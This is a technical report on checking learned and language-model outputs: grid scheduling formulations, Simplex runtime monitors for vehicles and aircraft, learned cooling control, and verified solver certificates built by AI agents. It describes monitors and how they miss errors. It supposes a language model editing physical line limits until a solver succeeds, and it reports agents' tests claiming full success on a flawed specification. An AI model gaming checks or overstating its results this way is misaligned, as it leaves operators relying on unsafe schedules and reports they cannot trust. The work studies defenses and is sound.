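The second use of a language model saves engineers' time rather than computing time. In the system that Hu and colleagues built around GPT-4, an operator describes a unit-commitment problem in plain language. The model extracts the data into a structured table, and a validator checks types, sizes and ranges, including whether each generator's minimum output is below its maximum. The model then writes code for a commercial solver. If the solver or a later check of the schedule reports an error, the model revises the data or the constraints, for up to five rounds.

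Hu and colleagues report success on all their program-generated test scenarios. They measured solution quality by the optimality gap that the solver reported. That gap applies to the problem as the model wrote it, so it can be zero even when the formulation is wrong. They also checked the schedules against the original constraints, but they could do this only because the test problems already had a correct formulation. An operator who asks the model for a new formulation has no correct version to compare it with.

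A single missing line limit can make an optimal solution unsafe. The two generators in the dispatch example can each produce up to 100 megawatts, G1 at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour and G2 at 30. Demand is 150 megawatts. Suppose G1 supplies customers through a line rated at 70 megawatts, while G2 is next to them. The cheapest safe schedule then runs G1 at 70 megawatts and G2 at 80, for 3,800 dollars an hour.

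If the language model leaves out the line limit, the solver returns a schedule of 100 and 50 megawatts that costs 3,500 dollars. As in the dispatch example, a price of 30 dollars proves a gap of zero, but only for the problem the model wrote. The schedule puts 43 percent more power on the line than its rating allows. It also costs 300 dollars less than the safe schedule, so the mistake looks like a saving.

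In unit commitment, Xavier and colleagues also dropped line limits, but they had the full list and checked the final schedule against it. Here the list is incomplete. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such errors, has a category for the related case of a constraint that appears in the model's mathematical description but not in the code. The paper notes that the solver may exploit the gap to produce unrealistically cheap plans.

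A trial run can easily miss the problem. At any demand up to 70 megawatts, G1 meets all the demand and the line limit has no effect, so the correct and faulty formulations return the same schedule. *ORGEval* (2025) gives a similar example from car production, where a wrong constraint leaves the best plan unchanged. A faulty formulation could therefore pass tests on low-demand days and fail on the busiest day of the year.

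Repair rounds can introduce this error. Suppose the model did include the line limit, and demand rises to 180 megawatts. G1 can deliver only 70 megawatts and G2 only 100, so the solver correctly reports that no schedule exists. If the language model then edits the constraints until the solver succeeds, it could do so by raising the line limit to 80 megawatts. The operator would get a schedule that overloads the line instead of learning that demand exceeds deliverable supply. A safer loop would let the model correct its interpretation of the request but never change a physical limit.

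### How often formulations are wrong

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that generated code returned a feasible answer up to 90 percentage points more often than it represented the right problem. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), this gap arose on problems that combine several requirements, where DeepSeek-V3.2 produced solvable formulations in 91.1 percent of cases and correct ones in 0.5 percent. Returning the solver's error messages to the model helps with only 21 to 31 percent of failures, because the rest produce no error message.

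*ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 121 expert-written optimal power flow tasks. Models that scored above 90 percent on general optimization benchmarks scored below 30 percent on these tasks. The results date from early 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

Some of the tasks require engineering knowledge to interpret correctly. For example, a request may mention a heatwave that makes power lines sag, without giving any numbers. The model has to infer that the line limits should be lower. If it leaves them unchanged, the schedule will be based on limits for cooler weather, even though no constraint is missing.

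In their training data, Shen and colleagues have the model describe only the changes to a standard formulation, within ranges that experts set. An operator could restrict the model in the same way, so that the standard line limits would stay in place unless the model explicitly changed them.

Another approach is to change the numbers in the request and check how the formulation's results change. Lian and colleagues push a number to an extreme and suspect a missing constraint if the optimal cost barely moves. But a constraint can be present and not affect the optimal cost in that case. Li and Hai (2026) found in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that their own version of this test flagged 54.9 percent of correct formulations.

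They replaced it with tests that follow from optimization theory, such as the rule that extra capacity can never make the best plan worse. In the example, setting the line limit to zero would leave the correct problem with no solution, since G2 alone cannot supply 150 megawatts, but the faulty one would still return 3,500 dollars.

These tests flagged no correct formulations and found 56.1 percent of the main types of error. Li and Hai call them sound because every alarm is justified. By this report's definitions for checkers, they are complete but not sound, because they accept many wrong formulations. They cannot detect a missing limit that makes no difference in any of the trials. They also depend on a list of quantities that a language model extracts from the text, so the tests do not cover a line rating that the text never mentions.

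### Checking the answer and the report

The operator may not see the solver's output directly, because a language model often summarizes it. In their tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose that such a system should report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed two kinds of check. Constraint checks test whether the solution respects physical and operating limits. Faithfulness checks compare each number in the report with the tool's output, within a tolerance such as one cent for costs or 1 percent for line flows. If either kind fails, the system should report the failure and withhold the numbers, which they call safe failure.

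The two checks catch different mistakes. If the solver returns 50 megawatts for G2 and the summary gives 80, the summary is wrong even though the solution may be feasible. A summary can also correctly repeat a schedule that is infeasible because it breaks a voltage limit.

Rojas and colleagues tested the design on 20 days of electric-vehicle charging data. Language models that wrote the schedule themselves left an average of 209 and 265 kilowatt-hours undelivered, compared with 28 for the solver. When the same models only read the request, called the solver and summarized the answer, their results matched the solver's on every measure. This took about 30 seconds, while the solver alone took less than one second. The comparison also tested whether the models read the request correctly, because the researchers ran the solver separately on the original data. In daily use, there would be no second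 run to reveal a departure time that the model had misread.

Neither check catches the missing line limit if the constraint check takes its limits from the formulation the language model wrote. The schedule of 100 and 50 megawatts satisfies every limit in that formulation, and the report gives the same numbers as the schedule. Both checks would also miss the error if the model misread a rating of 70 megawatts as 170 or loaded last week's version of the grid. Rojas and colleagues stress that a trusted tool can be wrong and that engineers should check its input assumptions, but their two checks cannot test those assumptions without an independent source to compare them with.

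The faithfulness score is also limited because it covers only numbers that appear in the report. A summary can score 100 percent even if it leaves out an overloaded line, or if it gives correct figures but wrongly concludes that the grid has plenty of spare capacity. Rojas and colleagues mention both omitted violations and overstated conclusions as risks. A program could partly address this problem by attaching the tool's full list of violations to every report.

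Another test shows that even a good check can accept unwanted solutions. A language model proposed repairs for 39 simulated grid faults, and a power flow program tested the results. The model removed all violations in 17 cases and reduced the total number of violations across all cases from 497 to 237. The program computed the score, so the model could not raise it by falsely claiming success. But the model was allowed to disconnect customers, and clearing all violations this way still counted as a full success. In the other 22 cases, violations remained because the system had no fallback solver.

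For physical limits, the remedy is to give the checker data that the language model cannot change. A separate power flow calculation using the operator's own grid database, which contains the line's 70-megawatt rating, would reject the schedule. This protects against missing limits but not invented ones. If the model adds a limit of 40 megawatts for the line, G1 produces 40 and G2 110, which exceeds G2's capacity, so the error is obvious. If the invented limit is 60, the schedule becomes 60 and 90 megawatts, which passes every physical check but costs 100 dollars an hour more than necessary. Detecting this error requires a lower bound on cost from a complete and independent formulation.

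Some instructions exist only in the request, such as keeping a generator off while a crew works nearby, so no one can check the model's interpretation of them against a database. Mathematicians have a similar problem when a program verifies a formal statement that differs from the theorem they meant. The operator can ask the system for a plain-language list of every constraint it added or changed, generated directly from the code rather than by the language model. Someone who knows the request has to read that list before the schedule takes effect.

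## Aircraft and cooling plants: a monitor with a backup controller

A grid operator usually has minutes or hours to check a schedule before it takes effect. A controller in a moving vehicle may issue ten commands a second, and a command that breaks no limit now can still make a collision unavoidable a few seconds later. The checker therefore has to finish before the next command is due and account for where the system could end up.

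The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, by Lui Sha and co-authors. An unverified controller, the proposer, normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified backup controller is the fallback. The checker is a monitor that allows a command only if the backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Unlike the fallback solver in scheduling, which does the same job more slowly, the backup controller often abandons the task, for example by pulling a car over, landing a drone, or flying a group of aircraft in circles.

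### Keeping the backup usable

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the monitor's rule precisely. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system executes command $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the backup's command, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region* $R$ is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves under the backup's control:

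$$s\in R\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in R,\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing.$$

The monitor allows a command $a$ only if $f(s,a)$ lies in $R$. When it blocks a command, the backup controller issues one that also keeps the system in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays there, whatever commands the proposer outputs. So engineers can use a neural network as the proposer and retrain it without repeating the safety proof.

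A monitor has to check more than whether the next state breaks a limit, because a state within the limits can still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. A language model's draft made the same mistake on a longer timescale when it switched off the generator for six hours just before demand rose.

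### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its neural controller asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, so it has to assume that the vehicle accelerates for the whole interval before the backup can act. In that time the vehicle covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from speed $v$ at deceleration $b$ takes $v^2/2b$, so the total distance is

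$$20\cdot 0.1+\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 0.1^2+\frac{20.2^2}{2\cdot 5}=2.01+40.80=42.81\text{ m}.$$

The monitor may allow the acceleration only if at least this distance, about 42.8 metres, remains.

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², so it would need about 53 metres to stop. If the monitor allows the acceleration with 43 metres left, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The collision happens because the monitor's specification overstated the available braking, not because its arithmetic was wrong.

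To allow for wet roads, an engineer can lower the monitor's assumed braking deceleration from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², but this also slows the vehicle on dry roads. With a sensor range of 50 metres, the steady speed allowed falls from 21.9 m/s to 19.6 m/s. This reduction of about a tenth applies on every trip, although the brakes are weak on only a few.

A slow check also lengthens the stopping distance. If the monitor takes an extra 0.1 seconds and the vehicle keeps accelerating in the meantime, the vehicle needs 45.7 metres to stop. When a grid solver overruns, the operator can keep the current settings a little longer, but a vehicle keeps moving while the monitor calculates. The designer has to include the longest possible delay in the formula or let the backup take over whenever the monitor is late.

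Few systems have a formula this simple. Phan and colleagues describe simulating the system for one step, or computing the set of all states it could reach within the step, as two common alternatives. If the set lies entirely inside the recoverable region, the command is safe even if the system's exact response is unknown.

### Switching, replacing and adjusting

Suppose 42.5 metres remain, slightly too few for the requested acceleration. A Simplex monitor switches to the backup, which brakes at 5 m/s². A *shield* replaces the forbidden command with a permitted one. If the vehicle can only accelerate, hold its speed or brake, the shield can hold the speed, since this needs 42.0 metres. A *safety filter* changes the command as little as possible. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the proposer wants, the filter solves

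$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s,u)\in R,$$

where $u$ must also be a command that the vehicle can carry out. Here the filter would reduce the acceleration from 2 to 1.23 m/s².

The gentler methods gain only a tenth of a second in this case, because the vehicle has to brake hard at the next check anyway. They matter more over a long run. In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, so one bad command can end the mission. They propose handing control back if a simulation shows that the neural controller won't trigger the monitor again soon, or if the system is far enough from the edge of the recoverable region. Handing control back at the wrong moment wastes time but doesn't reduce safety, because the monitor still checks every command.

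A filter has to solve an optimization problem at every step. If the solver fails, the filter has no safe command to issue unless the designer has provided a fallback. This is a minor concern when the command is a single number, like the acceleration in the example, but a serious one for an aircraft with many interacting controls.

Phan and colleagues also found that a controller trained behind a shield may not learn to be safe on its own. They trained neural controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms for a million time steps each. In one version, the shield replaced each unsafe command with a safe one, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller received a penalty for the unsafe command and the run ended safely. They then tested the controllers without the shield from 1,000 random starting positions. The controllers trained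 on replacements eventually issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. A controller's good record behind a shield is therefore not a reason to remove the shield.

### Ground-collision avoidance in service

A monitor with a backup controller has saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled the aircraft up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun fitting the system to its F-16s in autumn 2014.

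The unverified controller in this case was the human pilot, not a learned system, and the backup was a fixed manoeuvre. The rescue is good evidence that a monitor can take over from an unreliable controller at the last moment, but it doesn't show how often, or in what situations, a monitor would need to override a neural network.

The design appeals to aviation engineers because their safety requirements are strict. Designers of commercial aircraft must guard against any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours, so test flights alone can't establish that a neural network meets the requirement. This design lets engineers concentrate the strictest analysis on the monitor and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, with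 the monitor as an addition.

ASTM International's standard practice for this approach, F3269, covers the use of run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems with complex functions. A complex function may be a neural network or conventional software, so the standard can apply to an aircraft with no machine learning on board.

### Neural networks in groups of simulated F-16s

Proving that a backup controller is safe can be as hard as proving it for the main one, especially if many aircraft have to avoid each other. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) Their monitor checks a complete plan at every step:

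1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the system into a state where it can remain safe forever.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and executes its first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check doesn't finish in time, the monitor executes the next command of the last sequence it stored.

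A stored sequence has already passed the check, so it remains safe to use even if both controllers fail. The system only needs one safe sequence to start with. For the aircraft, this was flying in clockwise circles indefinitely.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that a sound monitor keeps the system safe whatever the two controllers produce. A monitor that rejects everything is also sound, but it would leave the aircraft circling until they ran out of fuel. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the monitor never overrides the main controller. The monitor must be complete as well as sound, the main controller must propose only commands from which recovery is possible, and the backup must always find a safe sequence if one exists.

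In the F-16 study, the neural networks were the backup controller, while the main controller flew each aircraft towards a point on the far side of a circle. The networks are compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft on how to turn to avoid another. For larger groups, the researchers ran a copy for each pair and followed the advice about the closest aircraft, although nobody had proven that this adaptation was safe.

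All the aircraft started on the edge of the circle, flying toward the centre at 807 feet per second. If they had flown straight on, they would have collided there. The monitor required a horizontal separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. It chose new commands every two seconds.

| Aircraft | Diameter of starting circle | Closest approach, networks without the monitor | Closest approach, with the monitor |
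|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft and with fifteen, the networks alone were unsafe and the monitor prevented the failure. With four, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours. The monitor allowed much more direct routes because it intervened only when the 1,500-foot limit was at risk, but the aircraft also came much closer together. The main controller can still use up any separation beyond what the specification requires, so an operator who prefers 5,000 feet has to put that distance into the specification.

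All the results come from simulations in which the monitor predicted each aircraft's path with the same model that moved the aircraft, so the study didn't test what happens when the model is wrong. With fifteen aircraft, the closest pair came within half a foot of the monitor's limit, and even a small prediction error could have brought them closer than the limit allows. Protection against such errors comes from the 1,000-foot margin between that limit and the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

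The check might also be too slow for real use in its published form. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor handles all fifteen in turn, it can simulate only about seven seconds of flight within a two-second step, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Running each aircraft on its own processor would extend this to about 110 seconds. A late check wouldn't endanger the aircraft, since the monitor would fall back on its stored sequence, but frequent delays would keep them from reaching their destinations.

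A monitor can allow for errors by checking every state the system might reach instead of a single predicted path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots with bounded errors in their sensors or movements, and the check took about two milliseconds. But those robots move according to simple linear equations. The model of the fifteen aircraft has 240 variables and nonlinear equations, and the researchers thought an existing tool for such calculations was unlikely to handle it.

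Recent work extends the idea to vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a research programme in which a Simplex layer supervises the learned controller while the system runs. The large models would help interpret the scene and plan, but wouldn't control the machine directly. Their errors could still affect the monitor. If a vision model reports an obstacle at 50 metres when it is at 40, the braking calculation uses the wrong distance. Zheng and colleagues therefore want perception software to report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for.

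### Data-centre cooling in 2018

Cooling plants respond more slowly than aircraft, so a controller has more time to check its decisions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted the effects of many possible combinations of settings. The system discarded combinations that broke its safety constraints or whose predicted benefit was too uncertain, then chose the one with the lowest expected energy use. The local control system checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them.

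The fallback was the set of conventional rules that had run the plant before. Operators could return to these rules at any time, and the system switched to a neutral state automatically if it violated a safety constraint. The transfer was gradual because a sudden change in settings could disturb the plant.

An earlier version only made recommendations, which staff carried out by hand. It saved around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The autonomous version improved on past performance by 12 percent at first and by about 30 percent after nine months. Gamble and Gao confined it to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. That may explain part of the difference from the earlier 40 percent, though the two figures may come from different sites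 or conditions.

The local check had the right structure for an independent checker because it ran in the data centre and used its own constraints. Gamble and Gao don't report what those constraints were or how often the check rejected a command. Google trusted the arrangement enough to use it, but readers can't tell from their account how much of the safety came from the check and how much from the learned system sending safe commands.

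### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor in far more detail. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested it on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller alternated with Trane's rule-based controller, usually daily. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial complex, after adjustment for outdoor temperature and cooling demand.

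Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It then applied two kinds of constraints. The 59 constraints on the settings themselves, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller, were easy to guarantee because a program can test them directly. The other 24 concerned what the sensors would show over the next 15 minutes, and here the controller relied on its own predictions. Ten neural networks estimated each future reading. The controller discarded an option if the average estimate $\mu$ plus the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten estimates exceeded the limit $u$, so an option passed only if

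$$\mu+\sigma\le u.$$

This test is not sound, because the standard deviation provides a margin when the networks disagree but not when all ten make the same mistake. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues kept their learned cost estimate out of the feasibility test for a battery. Luo and colleagues had no exact model of the buildings, and developing one for each site would have been expensive. They accepted occasional small violations of these 24 constraints, which mostly protected comfort and normal operation. In the trial, the learned controller met the constraints about as often as the conventional rules did.

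Luo and colleagues also found that a network can predict accurately and still be useless for checking commands. The conventional controller had kept many settings constant, so the historical data barely showed the effect of changing them. Early networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the plant's current state. Their average error was low, but they would have predicted nearly the same outcome for a safe command and a dangerous one. The researchers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then reduced the number of inputs and trained only on data from the learned controller, which had tried more varied settings.

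The networks' predictions covered only the next 15 minutes, but some decisions have consequences that last longer. To prevent wear, a chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so turning one off is safe only if the others can meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues left this decision to hand-written rules. This resembles the split in a Simplex system, with simple rules handling the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

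The constraints could also be too strict. Sometimes they conflicted and ruled out every option, so the controller handed the plant back to the conventional rules. In other cases, they kept the learned controller from taking sensible actions that the conventional one took. Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. The researchers worked with Trane to loosen the constraints, which gave the learned controller more options but also changed what the check guaranteed. The trial was too short to measure how much this helped.

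The trusted base also includes the sensors. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 degrees. The learned controller learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees, which still gave a reading of 45 in the pipe. This was a valid correction that saved energy if the chiller's sensor was wrong, but if the pipe's sensor was reading low, the water was really at 47 degrees and the plant exceeded its limit while the pipe's reading stayed within it.

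The building's own control system could also check and modify commands, and staff could switch the learned controller off at any time. If the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, the plant automatically returned to the conventional rules, and someone had to turn the learned controller back on by hand. This fallback happens after a violation, whereas the Simplex monitor has to act before one. Reacting afterwards is acceptable when water is slightly too warm, but not when an aircraft is close to the ground.

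The savings were largest in cool weather and at low demand, when the plant had spare capacity and the controller had more choices. They were smaller when the equipment ran near its limits. The tests ran between the hot and cool seasons, so savings over a full year in a hot climate might be smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the study as two field experiments, not as proof of a lasting rollout.

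### Learned cooling control in 2026

Learned cooling control has since become a commercial product. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use in data centres and double-digit energy savings, but warns that the figures are not always comparable and may not reliably predict another operator's savings. The industry's best-known benchmark is still the 40 percent saving that Google reported in 2016. It is unclear whether Google's 2018 system still runs in its original form.

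At the start of 2025, Trane bought BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that makes software for controlling building temperatures. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* reports that their network includes more than 68,000 buildings and describes plans for AI agents that adjust temperatures without human intervention.

Cooling AI data centres is a harder control problem, because thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling software, says its learned controller monitors the power draw and adjusts the cooling before the heat reaches the coolant. By the company's own figures, this reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent compared with a well-tuned conventional controller in tests on working clusters. Phaidra says it is now extending the system across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud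 provider CoreWeave. It also says the controller shortened the response from several minutes to less than ten seconds, so a separate check on each command would have to finish within seconds.

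## Machine-checked proofs: solver certificates and AI-written mathematics

Questions in pure logic and mathematics don't involve sensors or physical systems, so a checker can come much closer to a complete guarantee than a monitor on an aircraft or in a cooling plant can. Since the early 2000s, researchers in automated logic have built solvers that produce proofs for other programs to check. Users of the best of these tools have to take very little on trust. The solvers that schedule power grids do not yet match them.

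### Why some answers need a proof

A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. If it finds them, the formula is satisfiable, and anyone can check the answer by substituting the values. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that every combination of values fails, so no single combination can confirm it. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

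The negative answer is often the important one. An engineer may ask whether an attacker has any path into a network, or whether any schedule can meet tomorrow's demand. Testing the proposed path or schedule exposes a wrong "yes", but a wrong "no" can go unnoticed because it gives the engineer nothing to test.

Calling a solution optimal means that it works and that no better one exists. *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) settled such a question for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons, each of which swaps two values if they are in the wrong order. The smallest network for eleven values has 35 comparisons. A program can confirm that 35 are enough by running a known network of that size on all 2,048 sequences of eleven zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these sorts any eleven values.

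A large computer search was needed to prove that a network with 34 comparisons cannot sort eleven values. The search produced a certificate, which Harder checked with a program verified in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a system in which people write proofs in a formal language and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. By an older theorem, a twelfth value requires at least four more comparisons, so the best known network for twelve values, which uses 39, is also optimal.

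### A refutation in two steps

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. The formula has two variables and four clauses, where $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not":

1. $x\vee y$
2. $x\vee\neg y$
3. $\neg x\vee y$
4. $\neg x\vee\neg y$

The proof adds two more clauses. Step 5 adds the clause $x$, with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that $x$ is false. Clause 1 then forces $y$ to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so $x$ must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which no values can satisfy, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes $x$ true, and clause 3 then forces $y$ to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Therefore, no values of the variables satisfy all four original clauses.

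The hints list the clauses in the order the checker needs them, so it never has to search. A wrong hint can only make a step fail. This format is called LRAT. An older format, DRAT, omits the hints, so the checker has to find the clauses itself, which takes longer and requires a more complicated program.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) measures how much hints speed up proof checking. The paper's format resembles LRAT, and a complete checker for it fits in 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C checked proofs for 280 competition problems in 14 minutes, while drat-trim, a standard checker for the older format, took more than 30 hours. The 14 minutes exclude the time a modified version of drat-trim took to add the hints beforehand.

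Even a short checker can contain a bug, as LEDA's matching checker did. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues therefore described their checking rules in Coq, another proof assistant, and proved that a checker following them never accepts a proof that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. The checker that Coq generated from this description was about as fast as drat-trim. It also confirmed a 200-terabyte proof that the whole numbers up to 7,825 cannot be split into two groups without one of them containing a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5.

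Proofs became routine for SAT solvers partly because the main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required them since 2013, a requirement reported in *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* (Libal and Steele, 2017). The paper also mentions that Lingeling, a leading solver with many industrial users, turned out to have a bug after years of use.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Verified checkers, which test solvers' answers, used to take experts a lot of work. Philipp, of the German company secunet, had AI agents write them without trusting either the agents or the solvers. The agents, mostly instances of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications but read none of the generated code or proofs.

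The work starts from a weakness in program verifiers. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, translates the claim that a program meets its specification into logical queries. It sends these to z3, an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic and other theories as well as true-or-false variables. Verus accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, so a bug in z3 can make Verus accept a faulty program.

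Philipp's agents modified z3 to write a certificate with each such answer. They did the same for clingo, a solver for answer-set programming, in which users describe a combinatorial problem as a set of rules. For nearly every certificate format, the agents built two checkers. They wrote the first in Isabelle and proved it sound. The second is a faster Rust program, which Verus verified against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. The system counts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts its certificate.

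This arrangement would be circular if the Rust checkers depended on unchecked answers from z3. The system therefore also certifies every answer z3 gave while Verus verified the checkers. Certification shows only that a query is unsatisfiable, so a second step, validation, recomputes the query from Verus's intermediate code and compares it with the one z3 received.

All 3,726 queries passed both steps. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involve the bit-level arithmetic of computer processors and went to the only checker for their format.

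| Program that Verus verified | Queries | Time for Verus | Time for certification and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| SAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example programs | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

Overall, checking took about as long as the verification itself, but the ratio varied widely. The answer-set checker took seven times as long as verification, while the SMT checker took little more than half as long. For SAT, the new verified checker matched the speed of lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, and took about 0.4 times as long with eight processor threads.

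Philipp ran clingo, a solver for answer-set programming, 16,015 times with 100 combinations of options. In 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the format didn't support the options. Of the remaining 15,693 runs, 15,662 produced proofs that both checkers accepted, and 31 produced no valid proof. Philipp puts the time for proof output at about 1.16 times the solving time.

These success rates come from a test set that Philipp built. About 95 percent of the 3,726 queries came from verifying the system's own checkers. Nine of the example programs came from Philipp's earlier tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore what Verus can do. The answer-set problems came from the same families as those the agents had to pass during development. Philipp acknowledges that this coverage doesn't predict results for other people's code. The paper has a single author, and all its timings come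 from one laptop that was also doing other work. Others can rerun the checks and should get the same verdicts, but they can't reproduce how the agents wrote the programs.

### Defects in existing solvers and checkers

The new checkers also served as a reference for testing established tools. Philipp reports errors in three proof checkers and five solvers and gives a small example that reproduces each error.

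One of the errors is in drat-trim. A formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false has a solution. If the second requirement appears in the file as −010, however, drat-trim interprets the leading zero as base-eight notation and converts the number to −8. Variable 8 then has to be both true and false, so drat-trim accepts a proof that the formula has no solution. A checker included with drat-trim, for the format with hints, accepted an empty clause without supporting hints.

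The solver errors included wrong claims of optimality. In one case, clasp, the search engine inside clingo, was minimizing two ranked objectives and reported 1 and 2 as the optimal values. A solution with values of 1 and −2 existed, and clasp found it when Philipp changed one option. The error affects an unusual form of rule that clingo's own translator avoids but other programs can generate. In z3, the theory of finite sets led the solver to report some satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable and some unsatisfiable ones as satisfiable, though Verus doesn't use that theory.

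Philipp reported most of the errors to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the clasp maintainers had fixed both errors reported to them, and the z3 maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. The fixes help confirm, independently of Philipp's own tests, that at least the fixed errors were real.

### What the system still trusts

The trusted base no longer includes the solvers and the agents. It still includes the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust programs, and the specifications. The specifications and their copies total about 5,100 lines, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. The Isabelle specification for SAT proofs is 26 lines. The trusted base also includes up to 8,500 lines of code that read input and print verdicts. No human reviewed this code, and Philipp relied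 on second implementations and systematic testing instead.

Agents' own tests were weak evidence. The specification used for validation failed four of six reviews before Philipp fixed it, although the validator had reported complete success each time. In one failed review, a reviewer constructed a false proof that passed every stage because two trusted programs read the same text slightly differently.

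Philipp also planted defects to see whether the system would report a false result as verified. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary software and procedures around them, which protect the specifications and determine which tests count, failed in six places. After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect, but Philipp notes that this result doesn't show it would stop a new one.

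The two checkers for each format are also not fully independent. Different agents wrote them, but nearly all the agents used the same model and may make the same mistakes. This matters less for the proofs, because two different verification tools check them. For reviews and specifications, where it is a greater concern, Philipp suggests adding a second family of models.

### How grid solvers compare

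A grid solver that reports an optimality gap makes the same kind of negative claim, that no schedule costs less than the stated bound. For economic dispatch, the dual prices already prove such a bound. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) describes a linear programming solver that controls its rounding errors. It returns either a solution with a certified gap below a threshold the user chooses or a certified finding that the problem has no optimal solution. The method did well on a set of numerically difficult problems, none of them from power grids.

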